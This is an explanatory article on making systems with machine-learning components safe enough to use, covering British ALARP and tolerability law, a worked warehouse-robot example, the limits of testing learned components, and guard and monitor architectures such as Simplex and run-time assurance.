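# Safety controls for machine-learning components: guards, monitors, operators and the decision not to deploy

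## What must be shown before a system with a learned component may be used?

Machine-learning components now help to steer cars, read medical scans and detect people near moving machinery. These are *learned components*, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. They will sometimes be wrong, and their developers can rarely say beforehand how often or on which inputs. Engineers therefore add other safety measures, such as devices that block dangerous outputs or people who can step in. Before anyone uses the system, its owner has to make the case that the remaining risk is small enough.

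British safety regulators require a risk to meet two conditions before it counts as "small enough". It must be *tolerable*, meaning below the level at which a regulator would refuse the activity whatever its benefit. It must also be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), meaning the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. Both ideas are older than modern machine learning, and ALARP comes from a dispute about a passage in a coal mine.

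### A robot among people

In this invented example, wheeled robots carry loaded shelves weighing half a tonne across a warehouse floor that human pickers also use. A camera on each robot feeds a neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled images to mark the people in a picture. Hand-written software uses those marks to slow the robot when someone is within five metres and stop it when someone is within two. The network is the only learned component, and the brakes, motors and speed rules are conventional engineering.

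The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. For this robot it might be a dry indoor floor, normal lighting, and adults on their feet in high-visibility vests. A picker kneeling behind a pallet in a dark coat is outside the ODD, even though the picker is still in the warehouse.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a robot driving towards a person whom the network has not detected. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the word more broadly for anything with the potential to cause harm, which would include the moving robot itself. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) acknowledges that a hazard can often be traced back to a more remote cause, and recommends choosing the description that is most helpful for finding practical controls. "Undetected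 person in the robot's path" is a good description by that standard because it directs attention to the camera, the network, the brakes and the route.

*Risk* is the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of that harm. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* states that both parts are needed, because a 1 in 50 chance per year means little unless we know whether it is a chance of a bruised shin or of death. A *control* is any measure that removes a hazard, makes it less likely or limits its harm. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with all the controls in place.

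A *safety case* combines these into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The robot's safety case might include the network's measured detection rate on upright adults, a bumper switch that cuts the power on contact, and a speed limit low enough that most collisions would cause only bruises. HSE requires a formal safety case only for certain hazards, and for those the owner has to demonstrate ALARP explicitly.

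### Where "reasonably practicable" comes from

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage that miners use). An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid or prevent the breach (CASCAIDr's 2017 case note on *Edwards v National Coal Board*). In 1949, the Court of Appeal had to decide in *Edwards* what "reasonably practicable" meant.

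Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

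The burden of proof matters as much as the scales do. Before leaving out a safety measure, the owner has to show that it is not worth having. The robot's owner cannot do that without at least a rough idea of the risk on the first scale.

Section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Ministry of Defence (2019) distinguishes three strengths of duty, of which this is the weakest. An absolute duty allows no excuse. A duty to do what is "practicable" requires whatever current knowledge and invention permit, regardless of cost. Employers may take cost into account only when the duty is to do what is "reasonably practicable". Risk specialists use the term ALARP instead of the Act's phrase, and HSE treats the two as essentially the same, except in formal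 legal documents.

Under ALARP, the owner starts from the presumption that a safety measure goes in, and can reject it only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The owner may therefore have to adopt a measure that costs more than its benefit is worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject. HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. There is no formula for cases between these extremes, and the courts have said little about which factors count. HSE tells its inspectors that an owner's inability to pay is no defence, because the standard has to be the same for rich and poor firms.

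In most workplaces, inspectors compare what they find with *relevant good practice*, the measures that HSE already recognises as meeting the law for that kind of hazard, so no computation is made. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, the owner has to argue from first principles how the risk compares with the sacrifice, which is harder when a learned component is involved.

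### HSE's three regions

ALARP on its own sets no upper limit on risk. An owner could in principle show that every further measure was far too expensive while the workers still faced a very high risk. HSE's tolerability framework sets a limit. HSE first developed it for nuclear power stations and extended it to all industries in 2001. The framework divides risk into three regions, with guideline figures for an individual's chance of death per year.

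| Region | Worker | Member of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the owner can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | between the limits | between the limits | The activity may go on if the owner has assessed the risk properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically |
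| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1,000,000 | below 1 in 1,000,000 | HSE does not usually press for more, but the legal duty remains |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", if society is willing to live with it for certain benefits and is confident that someone is controlling it properly. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because the risk is imposed on them.

HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern often decides whether a risk is acceptable well before an individual's risk gets near the limit. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. At a major industrial site, an event that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

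To use the figures on the robot, one has to turn a yearly risk of death into a requirement on the network. Suppose a picker crosses a robot's path 40 times a shift for 220 shifts, which makes 8,800 crossings a year. Suppose also that one undetected crossing in a hundred ends in a collision, since people mostly step aside, and that one collision in fifty kills. The picker's yearly risk of death is then

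8,800 × (miss rate) × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1.76 × (miss rate).

To keep the risk under 1 in 1,000, the network may miss at most about one crossing in 1,760. To reduce the risk to one in a million, it may miss at most one in 1.76 million. A trial of tens of thousands of crossings could support the first figure but would be far too small to support the second. Even the first figure is too lenient, because HSE wants owners to consider hazards together, and the same picker also works among fork-lift trucks and tall racking. The robot can therefore account for only part of the picker's allowed risk.

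An average miss rate can also hide a serious risk to one person. HSE assesses risk for a *hypothetical person* in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone in good health who is exposed to it for exactly forty hours a week, and asks for several such persons where one would not cover everybody exposed. Suppose the network misses each of 99 pickers once in 100,000 crossings, and misses the hundredth, who wears a dark coat, once in 100. The average yearly risk of death across all 100 pickers is about 1 in 5,200, well within the tolerable range for workers, but the risk for the picker in the dark coat is about 1 in 57. A learned component can easily fail unevenly like this, so choosing the hypothetical persons needs as much care as assessing the overall error rate.

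Nuclear regulators make the same kind of conversion. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from an annual risk of death of one in a million. It assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to the risk of death, and arrives at a benchmark of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people outside a nuclear site. The taskforce calls that overly conservative, since the average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year anyway. Part of its objection is to the assumption that harm stays proportional to dose at very low doses. In the robot's case, the most doubtful figure in the conversion would be the miss rate.

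### Two tests, and both must be passed

A system can meet either requirement and still fail the other. Suppose the robot exposes each picker to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death per year, well inside the tolerable region, and a bumper switch costing £100 per robot would halve that risk. If the owner has not fitted the switch, the risk is tolerable but not ALARP, and the fact that it is already low does not justify omitting the switch.

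In an old building, the aisles might be so narrow that the risk is still 1 in 400 after the owner has done everything short of rebuilding. Every remaining measure may well be grossly disproportionate, but the risk is still above the limit, so arguments about cost cannot justify accepting it. Normally, the robots would be kept out of those aisles.

Safety publications differ on whether a risk must be tolerable to count as ALARP. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce describes risks in the top region as intolerable "even if ALARP". The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), guidance for the process industries, takes HSE to mean that only a tolerable risk can be ALARP. In practice, the owner has to show under either definition that the risk is both tolerable and ALARP. The two requirements differ in legal standing, because the ALARP duty derives from the 1974 Act, while the three regions are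 HSE and ONR policy.

Passing both tests does not guarantee that nobody will be hurt. HSE says that an ALARP risk will sometimes cause harm, and that only stopping the activity removes the risk entirely.

### The order in which to look for controls

Engineers conventionally look for controls in a set order. They first try to eliminate the hazard. If they cannot, they build a barrier against it, then warn people about the remaining hazard, and rely on procedure last. Controls later in the order depend more on people doing the right thing every time. British rules on hazardous substances set out a similar order, which HSE cites as good practice written into law: avoid the substance or replace it with a safer one, then contain or ventilate it, and only then hand out protective equipment.

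In the warehouse, elimination would mean fencing off a zone for the robots or running them only at night, when the pickers have gone home. Engineering controls include lower speeds, lighter loads, the bumper switch, and a laser scanner that stops the robot for any obstacle, human or not. Flashing lights and painted lanes are warnings. Training pickers to use marked crossings is a procedural control, and asking a supervisor to watch the robots on a screen is largely one too.

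The person-detecting network is itself an engineered control for an older hazard, a heavy machine sharing a floor with people. Anyone who follows the order of controls therefore has to ask, before discussing accuracy, whether the machine and the people need to share the floor. Sometimes they do, and HSE accepts that it could not reject a design if the essence of the business would be impossible without it, though it expects such cases to be rare.

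A control can also create a new hazard. A robot that brakes hard whenever the network reports a person may tip its shelves onto someone standing alongside. HSE's rule for a different hazard of this kind is that the owner must also reduce the new risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and must drop the measure if the new risk, properly controlled, is still greater than the original one. A control that good practice requires, such as a guard on a machine, must be in place however briefly the machine runs.

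### Who uses ALARP, and what others use

In Britain the ALARP duty applies in ordinary workplaces, process plants, nuclear sites and defence. When the Ministry of Defence weighs a safety measure, it counts any loss of military capability against it. The 61508 Association reports that ALARP links risk management to the law in many other countries. Even in Britain the duty does not always apply, because some regulations implement European directives that set a different standard.

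Radiation protection uses a similar international principle, *as low as reasonably achievable* (ALARA), which ONR regards as broadly equivalent. It applies alongside two other principles, that a practice must do more good than harm and that no individual's dose may exceed a fixed limit. The United States has signalled in an executive order that it intends to move away from ALARA in nuclear regulation.

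Regulators elsewhere use the same few kinds of criteria. HSE sorts them into fixed limits that protect everyone equally, comparisons of cost with benefit, and requirements to use state-of-the-art technology, and its framework combines all three. Each has a known weakness when used alone. Fixed limits tend to push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, cost-benefit comparison sets no upper bound on risk, and a state-of-the-art rule would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicines factories.

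The British version is under revision. In a later case, *Quantum v Baker*, a judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, according to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The taskforce took up the point in 2025 and proposed legislation that would require only what is proportionate. It argued that ALARP had become a ratchet in the nuclear sector, and cited a reactor design whose developers added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. In March 2026 the government responded by promising to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to set up an expert panel on how the nuclear sector applies the tolerability framework, according to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. Ministers want the whole package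 in place by the end of 2027. Alison Downes of the campaign group Stop Sizewell C told Nuclear Engineering International that the changes were bad news for safety.

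## Why is it hard to find controls for a learned component?

Engineers who find a conventional program unsafe can compare its behaviour with a written specification, trace a failure to the faulty lines and correct them, or list the possible failures and add a control for each. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, explains why these well-tried remedies work badly or not at all on a learned component.

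### No specification to check against

Conventional assurance assumes a written specification of what the system should do for every input. Checking the program against that specification is a control because it finds errors before they can hurt anyone.

For the warehouse robot, the document would have to define exactly which images contain a person, and nobody can write that definition. Adelard points out that if engineers could state the correct output for every input, they could probably program the component directly, without machine learning. Instead, engineers write a short requirement such as "identify humans in the image" and leave the rest to labelled examples, so the training data become the real specification.

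Mistakes in such a specification are easy to overlook. If the people labelling the warehouse images ignored anyone more than half hidden by a rack, the network may learn to ignore such people too, and it will still score well on test images with the same labels. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, ask developers to show that labels are correct and that the data represent the conditions of use. Reviewers can check this, but checking the data gives only indirect evidence of how the network will behave.

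Without a specification, it is also unclear what counts as a failure. A system that plans its own actions may take an unusual route to its goal, and a supervisor might mistake the first steps for a malfunction and interrupt a correct plan.

### Failures without a faulty part

When conventional software fails, engineers assume that somebody introduced a design fault that inspection can find. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts together. Adelard considers it very difficult, and often meaningless, to blame a failure on particular weights. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note that researchers have linked some learned concepts to clusters of artificial neurons, but say this falls well short of the understanding that assurance needs.

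Sometimes the cause can be found in the data. Adelard gives the example of a model meant to find anomalies in X-ray images, which could learn to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive examples. Anyone who discovers this knows what to change in the data, but the network still has no faulty line of code to correct.

Engineers could stop looking for causes and treat the failures as random, as they do with worn bearings. Adelard considers this more practical, but the established methods start from how each part is known to fail, and nobody knows this for a learned component. A trained network also gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so it can repeatedly miss the same person, such as the picker in the dark coat.

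The British nuclear sector expects the case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts, and a learned component weakens both. The first is evidence of excellent work at every stage of production, which matters because each stage should catch faults from the stage before. If nobody can trace faults, good practice removes fewer of them. The second is an independent assessment of the finished system, but the assessors can do little with a trained model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs.

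### Repairs that cause new errors

Suppose the robot's owner finds out that the network misses the picker in the dark coat once in 100 crossings, and retrains it with thousands of pictures of people in dark clothing. The network now misses that picker once in 10,000 crossings. But the retraining also changes how the network responds to everybody else, and its miss rate for the other 99 pickers rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000.

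Under the earlier assumptions about collisions and deaths, the yearly risk of death for the picker in the dark coat falls from 1 in 57 to about 1 in 5,700. For each of the others, it rises from about 1 in 57,000 to 1 in 11,000. Most owners would accept that change, but they would learn how the risks had changed only by testing the new network on everybody again.

According to Adelard, predicting the side effects of a change is feasible only for the simplest models. Merely reordering the training data can change the result significantly. An engineer who corrects one function in conventional software can usually show which other parts the change could affect and re-test only those, but almost any change to a learned component's data, model or training process requires complete revalidation.

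The owner may also need to retrain the component for reasons other than errors, such as a new camera or a different floor layout. Adelard suggests that keeping the safety case up to date may be feasible only for systems that will change very little.

### A list of failures that stays open

In a hazard analysis, a team goes through the parts of a system and works out how each could fail. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, the team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "other" to the flows in the design, then looks for a control against each cause of failure it finds. The method depends on the team being able to name the causes.

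Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, examine a network that reads traffic signs. It may miss a stop sign or confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60 mph one. It may also read a sign correctly but misjudge where it applies, so a car stops on a motorway for a sign meant only for traffic leaving at the junction.

The cause of a fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 would have been harder to foresee. An Uber self-driving car first detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that its sensor systems then classified her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and "unknown", and because the labels kept changing, the tracking software never established her path. A list of failures that included "does not detect a pedestrian" would not have covered this, because the car did detect her. Developers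 now use better ways of combining sensors, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to assure those either.

Engineers can list the kinds of error a learned component might make more easily when its output is simple. If a component only sets a flow rate, its errors are values that are too high or too low, and engineers can be fairly confident that they have named every kind. They still cannot say which inputs will produce an error. They are unlikely to be able to list even the kinds of error for a system that plans long sequences of actions.

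### Why testing cannot fill the gap

The obvious alternative is to run the component long enough to see how often it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby work out how long that would take for an airliner. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes, so the permitted rate is about one failure in a billion hours.

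After *n* hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the best prediction is an even chance of surviving another *n* hours. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance of surviving a further *t* hours is then *n*/(*n* + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *n*. Even to predict only an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, testers would need a billion hours without a failure, or around 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies day and night would still take more than a century.

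The figures for self-driving cars are similar. The United States has a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles driven, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers as widely accepted. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that target is one fatal accident per 400 million to 4 billion hours of driving.

Airliners can fly with computer-based controls because their makers do not rely on testing alone. Suppose design reviews and analysis have made the engineers 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous faults. Testing then has to address only the remaining 5% of doubt. Under a method called conservative Bayesian inference, *n* failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10*n* more.

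The makers also do not have to cover the aircraft's whole life at the start. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin. Ten copies could complete that in six weeks. The first year's experience then supports the prediction for the next year.

The method depends on the initial 95% confidence, which engineers gain by understanding the design and removing its faults. They cannot do this for a learned component, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such components may not qualify for the method.

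The robot needs far less testing than an airliner, but still more than is practical. To keep the yearly risk to one in a million, the network can miss no more than one crossing in 1.76 million. To show that with 95% confidence, the owner would need about 5.3 million crossings in a row without a miss. A hundred pickers together make 880,000 crossings a year, so the trial would last six years, and the owner would have to restart the count after any retraining.

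Testers also learn less from each test than they would with conventional software. They normally test conventional software at boundary values, because its behaviour between them is predictable. A learned component can fail far from any boundary a tester would think of, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since a single high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers. In most applications, a person also has to label each test case or judge the output. Developers often save effort by setting aside part of the training data for testing, but this test set has the same omissions as the training data.

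### Missing figures in the ALARP argument

Bloomfield and colleagues say that an ALARP argument for a learned component has to consider measures such as extra network layers, self-monitoring, further testing and *ensembles*, which are groups of models whose outputs the system combines. The owner needs to know how much risk each measure would remove and how practicable it is to build and verify. For example, an ensemble might respond too slowly or cost too much to verify.

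For the bumper switch, the owner can work out both figures from the robot's speed and weight and the price of the part. A second network for detecting people is harder to value. Suppose each network misses one crossing in 10,000. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same crossing only once in 100 million. But if the same poor images cause both networks to miss, a *common-cause failure*, the second network adds nothing. It could therefore cut missed crossings ten-thousandfold, not at all, or by any amount in between, and the owner can narrow that range only by doing more of the testing that was already too long.

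With established good practice to follow, the owner would not normally need to do this calculation. But Adelard warns that methods for developing learned components vary so much and change so quickly that any description of good practice may soon be out of date.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest assuming the worst case when nobody can quantify the failures. For the robot, the worst case is a network that never detects anyone. The earlier formula gives an expected 1.76 deaths a year for each picker, which is intolerable, and only controls that do not depend on the network can reduce it. If the owner cannot find practicable controls, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend deploying the system in a limited way to gain experience, or considering whether to deploy it at all.

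### Three claims an owner can make

Adelard expects the safety case to be mainly about the system around the component, because confidence in the component itself is so hard to obtain. Adelard describes three claims that an owner might make about a hazard.

**The system tolerates the failure.** No output from the component can cause a hazard, usually because something simple limits what the output can do. For example, a valve may be unable to open beyond a certain flow, or a fence may keep a robot away from people. The owner does not need to know how often the component fails, but the claim shows only that the risk is tolerable. Adelard observes that a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe, so an ALARP argument must also show that the learned component is preferable to a conventional one.

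An automatic guard or a person can prevent harm when a learned component makes an error. For example, a laser scanner can stop a robot for an obstacle that its neural network has missed. The owner then has to know how reliably the scanner or the person will respond in time. Neither can check every output against the right answer, because a conventional device that could always produce the right answer would make the network unnecessary.

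**The component prevents larger risks than it creates.** A robot that handles radioactive waste will sometimes fail, but it spares a worker the radiation dose. The argument no longer holds if recovering a stuck robot exposes people to more radiation than doing the job by hand. Adelard also doubts that a small improvement on some inputs would justify a component with significant new ways of failing. Of the three claims, this one depends most on the component's failure rate, because that rate determines one of the two risks being compared.

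An owner can use different claims for different hazards in the same system. For the warehouse robot, a low speed might make light bumps tolerable, while the scanner guards against collisions that could crush someone.

### Changing the surroundings or changing the model

Some controls leave the trained model unchanged. The owner could install brighter lamps and a sensor that stops the robots when the light fails, so that the network receives only the kind of image it can handle. A more drastic change removes the need for difficult perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own track and so does not need a sophisticated system for recognising other traffic. These controls fit easily near the top of the conventional order, and engineers can assess them by conventional means.

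Other controls change the model. Developers can add training examples of rare but dangerous events, as Adelard suggests for a leak detector. They can also tune a classifier so that more of its errors are the safe kind. For example, they can set a face-recognition lock to refuse entry in doubtful cases, or the robot's network to report a person on weaker evidence, though the robot will then sometimes stop for shadows.

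*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) examines a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose actions that earn a high score. The researchers first mapped the clinical workflow around the model and looked for hazards in it. One was a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They turned this hazard into a safety requirement and redesigned the model to meet it.

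The approach started from a hazard that clinicians could describe precisely and researchers could measure in the model's recommendations. The evidence covers only that hazard and does not show that the model's other recommendations are safe. A conventional program outside the model could also control the same hazard by limiting how far the dose may change in one step.

It is less clear where changes to a model belong in the order of controls. Engineering measures normally rank above reliance on people, and redesigning a sepsis model seems to count as an engineering measure, since it affects every recommendation, whereas a doctor has to notice each bad one. But retraining can add errors that nobody predicted, and a doctor may catch a mistake that the developers never thought of. A fixed ranking would therefore be hard to defend, so the owner has to compare the evidence for the particular model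 change with the evidence that the particular person can detect the error and act in time.

### Trusting the component less, or assuring it more

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives. In the *dependability* perspective, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely before they rely on it. They cannot understand a learned component that well, so they trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that they can assure. In the *trustworthiness* perspective, engineers try to build justified confidence in the learned component itself through the way they develop, analyse and test it.

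The dependability perspective works well when a simple device can recognise danger. An unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace, and conventional navigation equipment can check that, whatever the learned component is doing. A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to locate other road users, which usually takes machine learning. Simple emergency braking doesn't need machine learning, but it deals with only some accidents. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore think that such systems need both perspectives, and treat them as ends of a spectrum.

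The most developed method at the trustworthiness end is *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), also from York. Paterson and colleagues argue that ordinary software assurance does not carry over, because machine learning involves activities, such as collecting data and selecting a model, that conventional development does not have. AMLAS adds an assurance activity to each stage of the work:

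1. **Scoping.** The developers establish what the component does in the system, where the system will operate and which hazards the component could contribute to.
2. **Requirements.** They translate the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model. "Stop at stop signs" might become a minimum detection rate at a given distance.
3. **Data.** They set requirements for the data that they will use to train and test the model.
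4. **Learning.** They justify how they created the model from those data.
5. **Verification.** They check the model on inputs that were absent from the training data.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the component still meets the system's safety requirements once it is part of the operational system.

Each stage has a template for its part of the safety case, and developers return to an earlier stage if the results are poor. For example, if the sign reader fails verification in low sun, they may have to revise its requirements and collect more images.

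Paterson and colleagues report applications in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. They focus mainly on conventional models trained on labelled examples rather than large language models, although the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says AMLAS may also be useful for general-purpose AI.

The main dispute is over how much this work proves. AMLAS requires developers to argue that their data and training choices will produce a model that meets its safety requirements. Adelard thinks demonstrating that link is challenging, "if not impossible", because nobody understands how the data and the learning algorithm interact to produce the model's behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby consider methods that aim at trustworthy perception to be good practice, but not yet an adequate basis for assurance.

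An owner can follow AMLAS and still build the system around guards. The two approaches differ in how much the safety case may rely on the AMLAS evidence. At the extreme dependability end, the owner's argument that the system is safe gives that evidence no weight. The owner still needs some evidence that the component works, because Adelard considers a system that almost never gives the right answer unsuitable for use, even if all its failures are harmless.

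## How does a guard or monitor architecture work?

In a guard architecture, a learned component's output reaches the brakes, valves or control surfaces only through simpler parts that engineers can specify and check with conventional methods. A *monitor* detects trouble, and a *guard* blocks, limits or replaces the component's output. A *fallback* then brings the system to a *safe state*, a condition it can reach and hold without danger. Some authors use "guard" and "monitor" for the same thing, and one device often does both jobs.

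### One control cycle

Suppose the warehouse robot runs its control cycle ten times a second, and a laser scanner on its front measures the distance to whatever is in its path. A picker in a dark coat is standing in the aisle, and the network fails to detect him.

1. The speed software receives no report of a person, so it proposes to carry on at 2 metres per second.
2. The monitor reads the robot's speed from the wheels and the distance to the nearest obstacle from the scanner. From these it calculates whether the robot could still stop in time.
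3. If there is plenty of room, the guard passes the command unchanged. If there is room only at a lower speed, the guard reduces the speed. If there is barely enough room to stop, the guard discards the command and switches to the fallback.
4. The fallback applies the brakes until the robot stands still. On a level floor, that is a safe state.

The monitor triggers the same stop for a person, a pallet or the end of a rack, without identifying which it is. The network's mistake about the dark coat therefore has no effect on whether the robot hits the man wearing it.

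### Why certification can rest on the simple parts

To explain the principle, Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, imagines that engineers have two programs for sorting a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The other is fast but too complicated for anyone to verify.

The engineers let the fast program go first. It can rearrange the items but cannot alter, add or delete any, and a timer limits how long it can run. When it finishes, a short checking program goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If the fast program runs out of time or its answer is wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead.

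The final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Sha points out that the guarantee would hold even if a human did the sorting. To certify the system, engineers must verify the restrictions, the checker, the timer and the slow program, but not the internals of the fast program.

Sorting is a favourable case because checking a list is much easier than sorting it. A controller's commands are seldom so easy to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a given steering command is the right one. Sha therefore uses a weaker test, in which the guard rejects any command that could take the system out of the region where it remains stable and accepts all others. This means the guard may pass poor commands, such as one that sends a robot on a pointless detour around the warehouse, as long as the robot can always stop.

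This division of work also makes the learned component easier to change. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an aviation standard written mainly for drones, lists quick redesign of the complex part after certification among the benefits. If the robot's owner retrains the network, the evidence about the scanner and brakes remains valid. The owner would only have to check whether the new network is still useful and how often it triggers the guard.

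The argument depends on keeping the simple parts separate from the complex component. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple parts, and that the simple parts always run on time. Designers can easily break this separation by accident. Conventional software usually resizes and cleans up a camera image before a network receives it, and designers may be tempted to give the monitor the same cleaned-up data. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the clean-up software then needs as much assurance as the monitor. In the robot, the scanner should have its own connection to the brakes.

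How little assurance the learned component may have is a matter of dispute. Civil aviation grades functions by *development assurance level*, from A, the most demanding, to E. Fenn and colleagues describe a common arrangement for conventional software, in which the monitor meets level A and the complex function it watches meets only level C. For a learned component inside a level A guard, they say, current processes make three demands:

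- The component itself must reach at least level C.
- The monitor must detect all the component's failures in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the component may disable the monitor.

They think isolation could meet the third demand but are unsure whether anyone can meet the first two. ASTM is more permissive and allows a complex function that has never gone through accepted aviation assurance.

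Requiring level C work on the component makes sense because the monitor may miss some dangerous commands. If the guard stopped all of them, that work would add nothing to safety. The monitor is likely to miss fewer when it detects the hazard itself, as the laser scanner does, than when it has to recognise every way a network can fail. ASTM permits both designs.

### Simplex, doer/checker, safety cage and run-time assurance

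*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other engineers who worked on the aviation standard, traces the idea to the 1990s. In 1998, Seto and colleagues proposed the name *Simplex* for pairing a high-performance controller with a simpler, better-assured one. Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001, under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity".

Sha's main example of the principle in use is the Boeing 777 airliner. Boeing developed the normal flight-control software for that aircraft, and it gives the best performance over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses the control laws of the older Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. While the normal controller is active, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable, because otherwise the secondary controller might take over an aircraft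 it could not fly.

In a *doer/checker* pair, the doer produces an output and the checker can only block it. Fenn and colleagues describe the same structure as an "active-monitor" design, in which the monitor disconnects the complex function or marks its output as invalid. Nothing replaces the doer, so the design suits functions that the system can temporarily do without. Fenn and colleagues contrast it with a backup design, in which the complex function must detect its own failure and trigger a replacement. The backup design is a poor fit for machine learning because there is little evidence that learned components can diagnose their own failures.

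A *safety cage* holds an output or a movement within fixed limits. Bloomfield and Rushby say that "virtual cages" can guard many robots, just as a *geofence*, a boundary drawn on a map, can guard an unmanned aircraft. The same approach works for components that are not computers. Sha mentions the pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient is the part that nobody can verify, but the pump can stay safe by ignoring presses beyond a set dose.

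*Run-time assurance* is the aviation term for a more general framework that can include all of these. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory were using the term by 2013, and ASTM published the first edition of its standard in 2017. The standard adds an *input manager*, which checks incoming data for consistency before the monitor uses it. It also allows several monitors and several fallbacks, which it calls recovery functions.

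| Arrangement | What it switches | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Control passes from the complex controller to a simple one | Before the system leaves the region where the simple controller can keep it stable |
| Doer/checker | The complex function's output is on or off | When an output fails the check |
| Safety cage | A command outside the limits gives way to the nearest permitted one | When a command would cross a fixed limit |
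| Run-time assurance | Control passes to one of several recovery functions | When the component or the whole system crosses a trigger threshold |

When a system has several monitors, two may call for different actions. A robot's scanner might call for hard braking while a tilt sensor calls for gentle braking because the shelves are leaning. ASTM's working group decided that designers must set the priorities beforehand, so that the switch receives only one instruction. Nagarajan and colleagues list conflicts between monitors among the problems that need more research.

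### Acting while the robot can still stop

A guard has to act while the fallback can still bring the system to a safe state. ASTM therefore uses two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of what is safe, and crossing it counts as a failure of the protection. The monitor acts at the inner limit, the trigger threshold. The gap between the two has to allow for delays and for what the fallback can physically do.

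For the robot, the outer limit is contact with a person. The guard has to act at a distance of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a) + e,

where v is the speed, t the reaction time of the scanner and brakes, a the braking rate and e the largest error in the measured distance. The robot brakes gently, at 1 m/s², so that its shelves do not tip. At 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and an error of 0.2 metres, it travels 0.6 metres before the brakes bite and another 2 metres while they slow it down. With the measuring error added, the guard must act at 2.8 metres.

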